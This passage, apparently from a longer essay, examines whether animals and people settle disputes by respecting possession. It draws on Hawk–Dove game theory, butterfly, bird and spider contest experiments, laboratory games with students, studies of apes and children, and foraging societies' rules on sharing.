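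In many societies, a host is expected to give a visitor food and a bed, sometimes better ones than the family has for itself, so the person at home yields to the newcomer. Hospitality avoids the problem of infinite regress because people are meant to take turns as host and guest, and handing over a dinner takes little effort. In network simulations by Foley and colleagues, where players can change whom they interact with, a rule of this kind usually beats respect for ownership.

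But a guest isn't much like an Anti-Bourgeois intruder, because he doesn't take the house and he leaves after a night or two. If he tried to stay for good, or stole from the house, his host would be willing to play Hawk. Hospitality also depends on ownership, since a host must have a house to offer. It is better to think of hospitality as a separate convention about small, temporary benefits, within a larger one that favours owners.

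Raiding has the opposite problem. Raiders do attack, and the people holding the animals often have good reason to flee, but raiders choose the time and the target, so they usually arrive in greater strength or by surprise. Holders who run from a stronger party are responding to its strength and would flee without any convention. Under Anti-Bourgeois, owners would yield even to an intruder no stronger than themselves.

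A successful raider would not follow the rule for long. An Anti-Bourgeois raider would have to surrender his new herd to the next raiding party, whereas real raiders surely meant to keep what they had taken. The people they robbed didn't accept the loss either. *The Secret History of the Mongols*, a thirteenth-century chronicle, tells how thieves stole eight horses from the young Temüjin, later Genghis Khan. He tracked them for days and took the horses back with the help of a boy he met on the way. In the story he is plainly recovering his own property, though one could call it another raid. A society with a lot of raiding looks more like one where everyone plays Hawk when they think they can win.

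Hospitality is the better example of the two because it shows that people can sustain a rule favouring the newcomer when little is at stake and roles often reverse. Neither example shows people routinely giving up valuable possessions to whoever challenges them.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations may be true of the same species, but they lead to different predictions about where the opposite rule should occur.

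If infinite regress prevents the rule that intruders win, exceptions should occur where rivals rarely meet again or lose almost nothing by moving. One could test this by comparing related species that differ in how long neighbours live side by side. If mistakes prevent it, exceptions should occur where owners seldom leave their territories and newcomers can see at once that a place is taken. An experimenter could remove owners for varying lengths of time, but would need to control for the fact that longer absences also let the newcomer learn the territory and become attached to it.

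Skyrms's explanation is harder to test because it concerns how a rule began. Suppose an experimenter gave intruders a slight advantage, so that they won 55% of fights. In an established Bourgeois population, intruders should still retreat, because they would lose 2.3 on average by fighting a determined owner. A population without a rule, however, should evolve towards Anti-Bourgeois under the same conditions. If intruders in the established population started attacking as soon as the odds favoured them, this would suggest that they had been responding to the owners' strength all along, not to a convention.

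If the stake is large, as in Smead and Forber's calculation, the rule a population already follows shouldn't matter. Owners would fight back even in a population where every other owner gives way. Researchers could test this by moving animals between groups with different rules, if they ever find a species that has both.

A more practical test would be to stop an *O. civitas* resident from leaving its hiding place and then introduce an intruder. If the intruder attacked, the spiders would be following something close to Anti-Bourgeois, and the experimenter could see from the fights whether owners have an advantage. If the intruder moved on, that would mean *O. civitas*, the most famous example of the opposite rule, avoids fights in either role.

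## What fights between animals show about the owner's advantage

An owner has usually arrived first, but it may also be stronger than the intruder or have more to lose, so watching owners win doesn't reveal why. Experimenters can separate these differences by catching an owner, letting a replacement settle, and then putting the first owner back. The replacement now has possession, but the first owner has lived there longer and may well be the better fighter.

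| Why owners win | Who should win when the first owner returns | Effect of a longer stay by the replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides follow a convention | The replacement, quickly, unless both animals think they are the owner | None, once both treat the replacement as the owner |
| Stronger animals become owners | The first owner | None |
| Holding the place makes an animal stronger | The replacement, once the place has had its effect | Large at first, then none |
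| Owners have more to lose | The first owner at first, the replacement later | Gradual |

An evolved attachment to possessions leads to much the same prediction as the last row, though attachment might grow faster than the place's real value. The account based on births, deaths and vacancies concerns how often intruders challenge owners across a whole population, so the result of a single return doesn't test it.

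### The speckled wood butterfly

In the summer of 1976, Nick Davies had just finished a doctorate on pied wagtails and had a few months free. He had spent a winter trying to do a removal experiment on them, but they were too hard to catch. In Wytham Woods, near Oxford, he noticed speckled wood butterflies, which are easy to catch, making short spiral flights in patches of sunlight. *Revisiting Davies 1978* (Sridhar, 2018) records his account of what he did next.

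Davies marked several hundred butterflies. Some males perched in a sunspot on the forest floor and followed it for 20 or 30 metres as it moved during the day. Others patrolled the canopy. When one of these came down into an occupied sunspot, the two males spiralled for a few seconds, then the visitor left and the owner returned to his perch.

Davies first removed owners to test whether the visitors wanted the sunspots. In every case, a newcomer settled in the empty sunspot and began to defend it.

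Davies then released the first owner after a newcomer had settled. The newcomer won every time, even if he had been there for only a minute or two and the first owner for several hours. This astonished Davies, who had expected residents to fight harder the better they knew a place, as he suspected his wagtails did. To check that the net hadn't harmed the owners, he released some of them onto empty territories, and they quickly settled again.

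Finally, Davies tried to slip a second male into an occupied sunspot without the owner noticing. He remembers this working only five times. When the two males discovered each other, they fought much harder than usual. Davies was so thrilled that he forgot to record which of them came back.

A convention would produce all of these results. If owners won because they were stronger, the first owner should have retaken his sunspot. Owners are also unlikely to have won because they knew the place better, since a minute is very little time to learn anything and the sunspot kept moving.

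Brief possession might still have made the newcomers more willing to fight, as two minutes in a shelter does to field crickets. But if possession makes an animal fight harder without making it stronger or the place more valuable, the effect is hard to distinguish from a convention. An animal can follow the rule "fight if you are the owner" by becoming more aggressive when it has something.

The weakest point is the check for whether netting affected the males. A male that flies back to an empty sunspot is healthy enough to fly, but being caught may still have left him less ready to fight.

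### Why later researchers rejected the simple rule

Austad, Jones and Waser questioned Davies's study in a 1979 comment, *Territorial defence in speckled wood butterflies: Why does the resident always win?*, and Davies replied in the same volume of the journal. The more serious challenge came from Sweden, where Wickman and Wiklund filmed fights between males of the same species for *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (1983). Fights there averaged 50 seconds on the first day and 85 on the second, compared with a few seconds in Wytham. After a week of activity the average fell to 10 seconds, according to The Irish Times' *Another Life*.

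Sometimes a Swedish owner left his sunspot of his own accord and another male moved in. Leimar and McNamara report that the first owner typically recaptured it after an aerial contest, the opposite of what Davies had seen. Nobody had caught the Swedish owners, so being netted may explain why Davies's males gave up.

Another possible reason is that sunspots were easier to get in Wytham. Davies found that most of the canopy males eventually got one, and he compares the sunspots to seats on a bus. He still thinks that his intruders left quickly because a place that would soon be vacant wasn't worth a big fight. This explains why one male left, but not why it was the intruder, since an owner could have found another sunspot just as easily.

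A sunspot is worth having. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) let virgin females choose between a resident and a non-resident male in a large enclosure with one sunspot. Residents got about twice as many matings, mainly because males usually discovered females flying through the sunlight. But how hard a male should fight for a sunspot depends on how soon he could get another.

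In 1998, Stutt and Willmer suggested that owners win because they are warmer. A male basking in a sunspot heats up, and warm butterflies can fly for longer. If a male cools down in a net while his replacement basks, the advantage could pass to the replacement within minutes. This would explain Davies's second experiment without an ownership convention. It would also explain the long fights between two residents, since both had been basking.

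Davies told Sridhar that he hadn't considered temperature because the canopy was sunny too. However, the two kinds of male may differ in temperature for other reasons. Van Dyck and Matthysen, in *Thermoregulatory differences between phenotypes in the speckled wood butterfly*, found that darker males, which are more likely to patrol, had lower average body temperatures than paler males, which mostly hold territories. A lasting difference could help pale males become owners, but it couldn't explain why a replacement from the canopy beat the owner he had just replaced.

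In *Residency effects in animal contests* (2004), Kemp and Wiklund rejected both the convention and the temperature explanation. They concluded from controlled experiments that naturally aggressive males accumulate as residents. Kokko and colleagues add that the males in these experiments always started fighting immediately, so intruders did not respect ownership, and residents won because they were better competitors.

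This conclusion fits the Swedish observations but makes Davies's result even stranger. If aggressive males accumulate as owners, the replacements in his experiment should have been less aggressive and should have lost.

Factors other than aggressiveness also matter. Leimar and McNamara describe an experiment in a large outdoor cage in which males that had recently met females near a territory, and so had reason to think it more valuable, persisted longer in contests over it and were more likely to win. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that when neither male was clearly the owner, males that explored more and were more active tended to win. Age and body shape had little influence, and boldness was a poor predictor.

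The original study was still well regarded in 2007, when Gintis called it "elegant and unambiguous" (quoted in Bet On It's *Gintis on the Evolution of Private Property*). According to a textbook caption from Oxford University Press, biologists have now rejected the claim that the resident always wins. Davies agrees that he accepted an arbitrary rule too quickly, and he suspects that ownership usually goes with some real difference in fighting ability.

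### Are the butterflies fighting at all?

Butterflies have no teeth, claws or horns, and rivals in many species don't touch each other when they fight in the air. These contests are hard to explain with the Hawk–Dove game, in which an intruder retreats only because losing a fight would harm it.

Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, argues that the spiral flights are mistaken courtship. On this view, a male can't reliably tell the sex of another butterfly in flight, so two males chase each other in the hope of mating. Each gives up when the other seems too unlikely to be a receptive female. The more persistent male ends up with the sunspot, and an observer records him as the winner.

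Takeuchi suggests that owners would persist for longer because a male that has spent time in a place runs less risk there, for instance from predators. In the hairstreak *Chrysozephyrus smaragdinus*, males that had occupied a territory for longer chased for longer, and they tended to win regardless of their size or physical condition. Mistaken courtship could also explain Davies's long fights, because two residents would both persist. It might also explain why owners gave up so quickly after he had netted them, since being caught would give them reason to treat the place as dangerous.

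Experiments with colour support the idea of mistaken courtship. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* describes a study of black swallowtails in which researchers made some males look like females. Flights lasted longer when at least one of these males took part, as mistaken courtship predicts, because a rival that looks like a female should hold a male's attention for longer. Males with their natural colours won more contests.

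In another study, speckled wood males with an artificial red spot were more likely to win than males with a green one. The proposed explanation is that red made a male less attractive, so his opponent lost interest sooner. The researchers had added the spots only to tell the males apart. Davies also marked his butterflies with several colours, and he regrets never checking whether the colours affected the results.

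*Uncertainty about flying conspecifics causes territorial contests of the Old World swallowtail* applies a similar explanation to a relative of the hilltop butterflies that Gilbert studied. If that explanation is right, neither Gilbert's experiment nor Davies's provides much evidence about Bourgeois, because a male that has lost interest in a chase isn't avoiding a fight.

But the flights still determine who gets the territory, as Takeuchi accepts, and in some species they involve force. Males of *Actinote pellenea* grab each other and fall to the ground in about 10% of their contests, and larger males tend to win. Males also grab females in the air, so even the grabbing between males could begin as courtship, though it may hurt a rival.

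Size doesn't consistently explain ownership in butterflies. In the studies Takeuchi reviewed, owners were larger than intruders in seven species and smaller in one. Researchers found no difference in seven species, though another study of one of those species found that owners were larger.

### Great tits, spiders and baboons

John Krebs did the kind of experiment on great tits that Davies had wanted to do on wagtails. He removed resident pairs, let replacement pairs move in, and released the original pairs after different lengths of time. The contests that followed were longer and more likely to involve physical fighting than those between neighbours or between residents and ordinary intruders. The replacements' chance of winning rose with the length of their stay and reached 90% after several days.

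The fights became more intense as the replacements' stay lengthened, up to a point, and then less intense. This makes sense if each pair fights harder the more it has to lose. After a short stay, the first owners have much more to lose, and after a long stay the replacements do. In between, the two pairs have about the same at stake, so neither has a good reason to give up first.

Krebs suggested that territories are harder for newcomers to defend because they have to deal with the neighbours, and that a territory becomes more valuable to them as they settle its boundaries. A convention could explain the long fights, since both pairs might regard themselves as the owner, but it is a poor explanation for a change that takes days. For a convention to explain that change, the first owners would have to gradually stop thinking of the territory as theirs.

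In the funnel-web spider *Agelenopsis aperta*, owners have an advantage only when the two spiders are similar in size. Kokko and colleagues cite Hammerstein and Riechert's 1988 study of two local forms of this species as evidence that behaviour changes with the payoffs.

A convention would also have limits of this kind. With V = 4 and C = 10, an intruder gains by attacking a determined owner only if it would win more than about 71% of its fights, so a slightly larger intruder should respect ownership but a much larger one shouldn't. But if owners merely had a small advantage in fights, that would also matter most between spiders of equal size. Contests between evenly matched spiders could distinguish the two explanations. Owners should win nearly all of them under a convention, but perhaps only a little more than half if the owner's advantage is small and the spiders can't detect it.

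In Sigg and Falett's 1985 experiment with a can of food, dominant male baboons robbed females but never other males. The same limit may explain this difference. A lower-ranking male can probably still hurt a dominant one, whereas a much smaller female would hardly ever win.

The baboons are better evidence for a convention than the butterflies are. The dominant animal held back, so the owner's strength can't be the reason. In Kummer's experiments, the female might have preferred the first male, which would have made her harder to take, but that explanation doesn't apply to a can of food. Five minutes with the can also seems too short to make the food much more valuable to its owner than to the other male. However, these baboons live together for years, so the dominant male may have held back because a fight over one can might damage a relationship that matters to both of them.

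A small jumping spider is another good candidate. Jacques and Dill (1980), in *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests*, put marked females on an artificial wall and watched two at a time in 22 one-hour sessions. The spiders alternated between wandering and sitting still. When they met, they raised their forelegs at each other until one retreated, and only three of the 304 contests led to physical contact.

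Spiders that were sitting still when a contest began won 74 of 80 contests (92.5%), while wandering spiders won 84 of 224 (37.5%), mostly against other wanderers. The same spider was sometimes still and sometimes wandering, and the pattern held however much time a spider spent wandering, so a lasting difference in strength can't explain it. A spot on the wall also didn't seem to be worth much. The spiders stayed in one place for an average of only 6.2 minutes, often stalked prey from more than 10 centimetres away, and defended their spots just as successfully when they weren't hungry.

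Jacques and Dill had some doubts. In the field, some spiders seemed to keep to a small area, which suggests that knowing a place has some benefit. The spiders also chose when to stop, so those sitting still may already have been in a different mood from those wandering. A spider sitting still might also notice a moving rival first.

### The 2006 survey

Kokko and colleagues compiled a table of studies that had examined the effects of both ownership and fighting ability (RHP). It has 100 rows, one of which is blank. Owners had an advantage in 77 rows, but in 14 of these they won only if the contestants were similar in size. Ownership had no effect in 21 rows and was a disadvantage in one, for the goldeye. Some rows combine several studies and some species have more than one row, so these counts are not numbers of studies or species.

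Most of the studies found that fighting ability mattered more than ownership. Kokko and colleagues found that the evidence for a strong owner advantage came mostly from cases where the opponents were about the same size, stronger animals had become the owners over time, or holding the place improved an animal's fighting ability.

In 19 rows, owners had an advantage although the researchers' measure of fighting ability had no effect. These rows include a dart-poison frog, a desert ant and the red-winged blackbird. They are the most promising cases for a convention, but they don't establish one, because body size is only one part of fighting ability and an owner may have more to lose even if it is no stronger. For example, the row for the great tit, one of the 19, includes a note that ownership may be associated with a difference in value.

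The table lists the speckled wood butterfly as showing no effect of ownership itself, based on Kemp and Wiklund's experiments. Closely related animals can also differ. Among four cave fishes and their relatives that one researcher tested, ownership had an effect in only two. In the signal crayfish, ownership helped adults but not juveniles. We should therefore not expect one explanation to cover every species in which owners usually win.

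### The challenges that nobody records

Most of the studies recorded who won fights, but models of ownership mainly predict whether a fight will happen. If intruders respect owners, there will be few fights to record, and those few will be unusual.

G. F. Turner's study of the mouthbrooding cichlid *Oreochromis mossambicus* analysed only encounters that led to a fight. Kokko and colleagues point out that this excluded the 95% of encounters in which the intruder retreated without fighting. Suppose owners won three of the five fights in every hundred encounters. Counting only the fights would put their success rate at 60%, but they would have kept their places in 98% of encounters.

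Counting every retreat as a victory for the owner causes the opposite problem. As Grafen pointed out, an intruder may only be looking for a vacancy or a weak owner. Suppose that an animal without a territory visits ten owners, leaves nine alone because they look strong, then attacks the tenth and wins. An observer would record nine wins for owners and one for an intruder, although the intruder never respected ownership.

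An animal that is only looking for vacancies does leave owners alone. Grafen thought the speckled wood intruders were probably doing this, and suggested that they would never enter a sunspot if they could see from further away that it was taken. Removing the owner, as Davies did, can show that a visitor wants the place, but not whether it leaves every owner alone or only the strong ones. To find out, researchers would have to make an owner visibly weaker and see whether visitors began to attack.

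Researchers can get some idea of how willing each animal is to fight by recording which one starts. In two species of crayfish, according to Kokko and colleagues, owners started most of the fights even when they were smaller. *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome* found that residency best predicted which lizard started a fight, while size, residency and making the first move all affected which one won. Owners in these species seem more willing to fight, not just better at it, but this could be either because they follow a convention or because they have more to lose.

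### Which experiment would decide the matter?

Kokko and colleagues recommend testing animals across a wide range of differences in fighting ability. Researchers would plot the intruder's chance of winning against its advantage in strength, then read off the result for evenly matched opponents. If intruders win fewer than half of those contests, something other than strength favours owners. Researchers would also separately measure each animal's willingness to fight, for instance by testing it against an opponent it can't beat.

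This would separate ownership from strength, but it wouldn't separate a convention from a difference in value. For birds with long-term territories, researchers could hold all the first owners captive for the same number of days and remove earlier replacements so that only the final replacement's time on the territory varied. If the first owners nearly always won, strength would be the best explanation. If their chances fell gradually as the final replacement's stay lengthened, a difference in value would be the best explanation. A sudden drop soon after the replacement settled would suggest a convention, provided that the place hadn't made the replacement a better fighter.

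Zebra spiders would allow a more direct test, because a spot on a bare wall has little value. An experimenter could match two spiders for weight and hunger, then put one on a clean wall a minute before the other. If the spiders follow a convention, the second should nearly always retreat. If strength or value decides, each should win about half the time. Twenty pairs would probably be enough, since if the contests were even, the first spider would win 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time. Filming would show which spider noticed the other first, so the experimenter could check whether the first arrival still won when the newcomer noticed it first.

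The experimenter would then repeat the test with slightly heavier second spiders. Under a convention, they should still retreat, because a slight advantage in strength doesn't make it worthwhile to attack a determined owner. If strength decides, they should win more often than not. The experimenter would have to count every encounter, including those where the second spider turned away before either had raised a leg.

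## Whether people in experiments settle disputes by possession

People may leave a stranger's bicycle alone because they fear the police, because their parents taught them not to steal, or because the owner might fight. Watching them doesn't reveal which. In a laboratory, experimenters can decide at random who holds what and let people take things from one another without breaking any law. Participants then have no reason to fear the police, but they may still be influenced by what their parents taught them.

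### A Hawk–Dove game for money

Marco Fabbri, Matteo Rizzolli and Antonello Maruotti ran the most direct test, in *Possession is nine tenths of the law*. They knew of no earlier Hawk–Dove experiment in which adults competed over something one of them already possessed. Their 474 participants, mostly students at LUISS University in Rome, played in groups of six. Each person played 30 rounds, each against a random member of their group.

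The prize in each round was 50 tokens, worth one euro, and losing a fight cost 100. Two Doves shared the prize, but sharing cost each of them 10.

| Payoff to the player on the left | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | −25 | 50 |
| Dove | 0 | 15 |

Suppose that players ignore any difference between them and play Hawk with probability p. Hawk and Dove earn the same when

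−25p + 50(1 − p) = 15(1 − p),

which gives p = 7/12, or about 58%. Each player then averages 15 × 5/12 = 6.25 tokens per round. (The paper gives 7.5, apparently an arithmetic slip.) If one player always fought and the other always yielded, the two would average 25, so a convention would make them four times as well off.

The experimenters introduced a difference between the players in five ways, each with its own participants:

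- In Gift, the computer gave the 50 tokens to one of the two players at random.
- In Labor, both players spent a minute moving sliders on a screen to the right position, and whoever placed more of them got the tokens.
- In Treasure Trove, both players searched the same 25 squares for a code, and the first to enter it got the tokens.
- In Master Red, the players did the same search, but the winner got only a colour label, red in some sessions and blue in others. Nobody held the tokens before the contest.
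- In Lucky Red, the computer assigned the colours at random, and again nobody held the tokens.

The two players then chose between Hawk and Dove, labelled A and B on the screen. The instructions never mentioned property, possession, owners or intruders. Holding the tokens had no effect on the payoffs, so an owner had nothing extra to gain by fighting. Players also saw the average earnings of each type of player in their group, so they could notice if a role or a colour mattered.

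### How often owners and intruders fought

The paper shows the rates of Hawk play only in a graph, so the figures below are rough estimates from its regression results. In Master Red, "owner" means the winner of the search. In Lucky Red, it means the player with whichever colour had come out ahead more often in that group's first ten rounds. The last two columns assume that the two players in a pair chose independently.

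| | Owner plays Hawk | Intruder plays Hawk | Only the owner fights | Only the intruder fights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labor | 73% | 32% | 50% | 9% |
| Master Red | 61% | 31% | 42% | 12% |
| Treasure Trove | 67% | 42% | 39% | 14% |
| Gift | 57% | 36% | 37% | 15% |
| Lucky Red | 54% | 52% | 26% | 24% |
| Mixed equilibrium | 58% | 58% | 24% | 24% |

In the 46 groups that played with possession, owners played Hawk much more often than intruders. If each group had settled on a rule by chance, about half should have ended up favouring the intruder, and owners and intruders would have played Hawk about equally often on average. The researchers concluded that possession leads only to Bourgeois coordination and never to Anti-Bourgeois. They mean that the opposite rule never became a convention, though in individual contests an intruder sometimes attacked and the owner gave way.

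The Bourgeois rule was also far from universal. Even in Labor, owners gave way in more than a quarter of contests, although they could expect about 26 tokens from fighting and only 10 from giving way. Players there would have averaged about 12 tokens per round, roughly twice as much as in the mixed equilibrium but less than half what they would have earned under a perfect convention. This behavior doesn't match partial respect in the population models either, because owners in those models always defend.

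### Possession or merit?

Luck decides the roles in both Gift and Lucky Red, so the treatments differ only in whether one player holds the tokens. Owners were about equally willing to fight in both, but intruders attacked 36% of the time in Gift, where the other player held the tokens, and 52% of the time in Lucky Red, where only a colour distinguished the players.

This fits poorly with the view that the endowment effect protects owners by making them more attached to what they hold. Here, possession seems to have affected mainly the intruder's behavior. Against owners who fought 57% of the time, an intruder could expect about 7 tokens from attacking and 6 from yielding, so intruders had hardly any financial reason to hold back.

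Master Red shows that people don't need possession to coordinate. Nobody held anything, but winning a search was enough for players to coordinate by colour. The Bourgeois outcome was about as common as in Treasure Trove, where the winner of the same search got the tokens, and significantly more common than in Gift. So merit seems to matter at least as much as possession. The Bourgeois outcome was most common in Labor, which combined the two.

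However, the computer didn't assign merit at random. People who were quick at the slider task became owners more often, and they may also have been more competitive, just as stronger animals tend to end up as owners. The researchers had measured each player's skill at the task beforehand, and controlling for it barely changed the results. But this may not fully account for competitiveness, since a person can be competitive without being good at the task.

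Lucky Red is the experiment's closest match to Maynard Smith's coin toss. In theory, a random colour that both players can see should work as well as any other signal, but a clear pattern emerged in only one of the 15 groups. Even the small gap between 54% and 52% is partly an artefact, because the researchers defined the "owner" as the colour that had already done better. A 2019 version of *Possession is nine tenths of the law* reported a "bullying" equilibrium, with very unequal earnings, when players had neither merit nor possession to go by. Presumably some people fought whatever their colour, and others learned to put up with the unequal earnings.

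These results support Sugden's argument that conventions develop from differences people already find prominent. A colour might still come to settle disputes in a longer experiment, since 30 rounds may be too few for people to discover a rule that nobody expects.

### Groups that coordinated without a label

Another experiment shows how well people can settle disputes without a visible cue. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) used a Hawk–Dove game in which two Hawks earned 0 each, two Doves earned 9 each, and a Hawk facing a Dove earned 15 while the Dove earned 3. Ninety-four students in California played in eight sessions. They could switch between the two actions at any time during each two-minute period, while a screen showed what they and their opponents were earning.

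In half the periods, everyone in the room played against everyone else. In the other half, the computer divided them into two groups, and each person played only against members of the other group. The participants didn't know which group they were in or which arrangement was in use.

When everyone played everyone, the rate of Hawk play settled at about two-thirds within seconds, as the mixed equilibrium predicts. When there were two groups, one group played Hawk increasingly often and the other less often. By the end of a period, their rates differed by about 60 percentage points. The same two sets of people differed by 23 points when everyone played everyone, which is roughly what chance would produce.

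A player in this game does better as a Hawk if fewer than two-thirds of opponents are Hawks, and better as a Dove if more are. Once the share of Hawks is slightly above two-thirds in the first group and slightly below it in the second, members of the first group gain by fighting and members of the second by yielding. Each change increases the incentive for the other. People don't have to know that there are two groups for this to happen, as long as they notice which action works better for them.

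The separation reduced fighting. Total earnings reached 77% of the maximum by the end of a period, compared with 55% when everyone played everyone. However, members of the dovish group were heading towards earnings of 3 each, while members of the other group were heading towards 15. The doves had little reason to revolt, because a Dove surrounded by Hawks gets 3 and would get 0 by fighting back. Oprea and colleagues still saw a burst of Hawk play at the start of these periods, which they compare to a vendetta that fades as people respond to their earnings.

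Chance partly decided which group won. The computer gave everyone a random action at the start of each period. When these actions clearly put the two groups on the same sides as at the end of the previous period, they finished there again about 90% of the time, but when the actions clearly reversed the sides, the previous winners won again only about half the time. The basic theory predicts that chance plays the same role in ownership, but in Rome possession shifted play in the owner's favour.

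Two differences may explain why these students coordinated when the players in Lucky Red, who could at least see a colour, did not. Each student stayed in the same group for the whole session and could stick with whatever worked, whereas the colours in Lucky Red changed from round to round, so players had to learn one action for red and another for blue. The students also had much more time to adjust. In an earlier experiment that Oprea and colleagues describe, with only 10 to 16 repetitions, two separate groups came within one player of complete separation in just 14% of cases. The role of owner in Gift also changed at random from round to round, so it is impressive that players there made any use of possession.

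### First arrivals in a virtual world

In the Rome experiment, the computer announced who had the tokens, but DeScioli and Wilson (2011), in *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, left participants to work out for themselves whether anyone had a claim. Ten participants at a time controlled characters in a virtual environment, where they could gather food, fight each other for it, and exchange it for cash. The food was spread evenly across the landscape in one condition and came in patches in the other.

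When the food came in patches, the character that arrived first was more likely to win. This pattern was absent when food was everywhere and costly fights were rare. DeScioli and Wilson conclude that people apply an ownership convention in response to costly fighting.

This fits Hume's idea that people have no use for property in things they needn't compete for. A simpler possibility is that people brought the same rule to both worlds but could apply it only to patches, because nobody can visibly be first to food that is everywhere. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the patches but letting players lose almost nothing by fighting. If the first arrivals still won without a struggle, avoiding losses from fights couldn't be the reason for the rule.

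Owners can also win more often even when latecomers challenge them. Someone who reaches a patch first may be more determined to stay, so a higher win rate alone doesn't show that latecomers respected the claim.

### Apes and children who could take without a fight

An intruder in a Hawk–Dove game always faces the risk that the owner will fight. Kanngiesser and colleagues removed most of that risk to see whether great apes and children would still leave another's food alone.

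The experimenters put two apes in separate rooms with an apparatus between them. Each ape used a stick to push two pieces of food along transparent tubes until they dropped onto trays. One ape's food always came in red paper and the other's in blue. Either ape could then pull any of the trays to its own side. In some trials both could do this at once, and in others one had to wait 45 seconds while its partner had free access to all the trays.

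Eight chimpanzees and seven bonobos took part, in 14 pairs. Another fifteen chimpanzees started the training but refused to take part or didn't pass. When one ape had free access, chimpanzees took all the food in 95% of trials and bonobos in 85%. When both could reach the trays, the ape that had worked for the food got 54% of it among chimpanzees and 42% among bonobos. Neither share differed reliably from chance.

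The researchers then gave a similar apparatus, with gummy bears in coloured containers, to 14 pairs of four-year-olds in an eastern German city. The experimenter avoided words such as "yours". Of the containers that children took, 93% were their own when both children had access and 94% when one had to wait. A child with free access took everything in only 4% of trials. Children took one or two of their partner's containers in 32 of 224 trials, but handed them back in 18 of those.

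Each child had earned two containers, so children who kept to their own were also sharing equally. The researchers think they did this mainly because of ownership, since about 60% of the children's relevant remarks while collecting the sweets were about whose they were, and almost none were about fairness. A version in which one child earned three containers and the other one would be a better test.

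The comparison between children and apes is not quite even. The children were in the same room and could object, which some did ("Don't take mine!"). An adult was also there, although she turned her back. The apes couldn't reach each other, so they had no quarrel to fear, whereas a child might have behaved well to avoid one.

The result is also consistent with apes playing Bourgeois. A Bourgeois intruder yields because the owner will fight, and here the owner couldn't fight and wasn't holding the food. An animal that respected possession for that reason alone would take everything, as these apes did. Dominant long-tailed macaques, for instance, respect a lower-ranking monkey's possession of a food container if that monkey can move it, but not if the container is stationary. Kanngiesser and colleagues point out that in such experiments the dominant animal may hold back out of fear, or because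 the lower-ranking animal can escape with the food.

The four-year-olds' behaviour is closer to property, since they left alone things that nobody was holding. In studies that Kanngiesser and her co-authors cite, toddlers win fights over their own toys even when another child has them, and preschoolers give more weight to being told who owns a thing than to who is holding it. They also cite Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), among others, as evidence that preschoolers enforce other people's claims as well as their own. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* cites experiments in which adults could take money from someone who could not respond, and still respected that person's claim to some extent. The basic Hawk–Dove game can't explain this, because an intruder in that game has no reason to spare an owner who won't fight.

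### Did the participants bring the rule with them?

The main objection to the experiments with adults is that every participant already knew the convention. A student in Rome has spent twenty years learning that people keep what they have, especially what they have earned, and he still knows this when an experiment avoids the word "owner". If the objection is right, the experiments show which cue people use to avoid a fight, but not how that cue came to favour the owner.

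This seems right about origins, and the researchers say that their experiment can't separate nature from nurture. A different design could at least show how firmly people hold to the rule. Each participant would play fifteen rounds against computer opponents that followed Anti-Bourgeois, then play against other participants who had done the same. If the group kept favouring intruders, possession would be a signal that people can use to favour either side. If the group drifted back to favouring owners, participants must have come to the experiment with something stronger than a habit of following the local rule.

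*Possession is nine tenths of the law* cites research on young children as pointing to an innate disposition to respect property. But four-year-olds have already been told many times that something isn't theirs, so studies of children who grow up with different rules help test this interpretation.

Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2019), in *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies*, tested 152 children aged five to seven from four societies. They assigned each child to one side of an apparatus and marked the resources with colours. When the partner was present, most children took their own things and left the partner's alone. When the partner was absent, some children in every society still did so, but the number varied considerably between societies. Leaving things alone in front of the owner seems to be widespread at this age, while respect for an absent owner depends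 more on where a child grows up. This difference roughly matches the distinction between possession and property, though children may also behave better in front of a partner because they expect a protest.

The rule that the first possessor is the owner doesn't seem to develop at the same age everywhere. Western preschoolers often judge ownership this way, and some researchers had suggested that the bias might be innate. Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello (2015), in *Late emergence of the first possession heuristic*, showed videos to 112 Kikuyu children in Kenya, aged five to nine, and found that the rule appeared later among them. A separate check with 20 five-year-olds confirmed that they understood the videos, so confusion doesn't explain the delay. The delay counts against an innate rule that is ready by preschool age. But the children were judging who owned something, not deciding whether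 to fight for it, and a child who doesn't yet think that the first possessor is the owner may still hesitate to grab a toy from someone's hands.

Effort may be a more widely shared cue. Kanngiesser and colleagues cite studies in which young children from diverse societies recognised that working on a thing gives a person a claim to it. If that finding holds up, the students in Labor may have relied on an idea less specific to their upbringing than "first come, first served".

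## Whether private property arose with farming and storage

In many foraging societies, a hunter has little say over an animal he has killed, even if young children everywhere recognise that work gives a person a claim. Hartley (2019) gives several examples in *The continuing evolution of ownership*. The Netsilik of Arctic Canada cut a seal into fourteen portions, and twelve go to sharing partners outside the hunter's close circle. Among the Ache of Paraguay, it was long taboo for a hunter to eat from his own kill. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, the owner of the arrow that first hit the animal distributes the meat. Hunters often swap arrows, so the owner may not have been on the hunt.

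These people do have property, since the !Kung rule works only if everyone knows whose arrow it was, but holding the meat doesn't make someone its owner. If respect for possession is as old and general as the animal evidence suggests, we need to explain why so many mobile foragers set it aside for large game, and why private claims to crops and stores spread mostly within the past 12,000 years.

### When a resource is worth defending

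The anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith proposed in 1978 that people defend a resource only when exclusive use is worth the effort of keeping others away. This is most likely when the resource is dense and predictable, which makes it economically defensible.

Suppose a grove yields 10 baskets of nuts a year. A family that leaves it open gets 4 of them. A family that guards it gets all 10 but puts in effort worth 3 baskets, leaving it 3 better off. If the same trees were scattered across a valley, guarding them might take effort worth 20 baskets. If they bore nuts only one year in four and nobody knew which year, guarding would gain the family an average of 1.5 baskets a year, which is less than the effort it takes.

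Dyson-Hudson and Smith compared neighbouring peoples of the American Great Basin. The Western Shoshone, whose food was sparse and unpredictable, didn't defend territories, while the Owens Valley Paiute, whose food was denser and more reliable, did. According to Hartley, the !Kung and some groups in northeastern America change their rules with the seasons, living communally when large game is plentiful and splitting up into separate plots when they depend on small game and plants.

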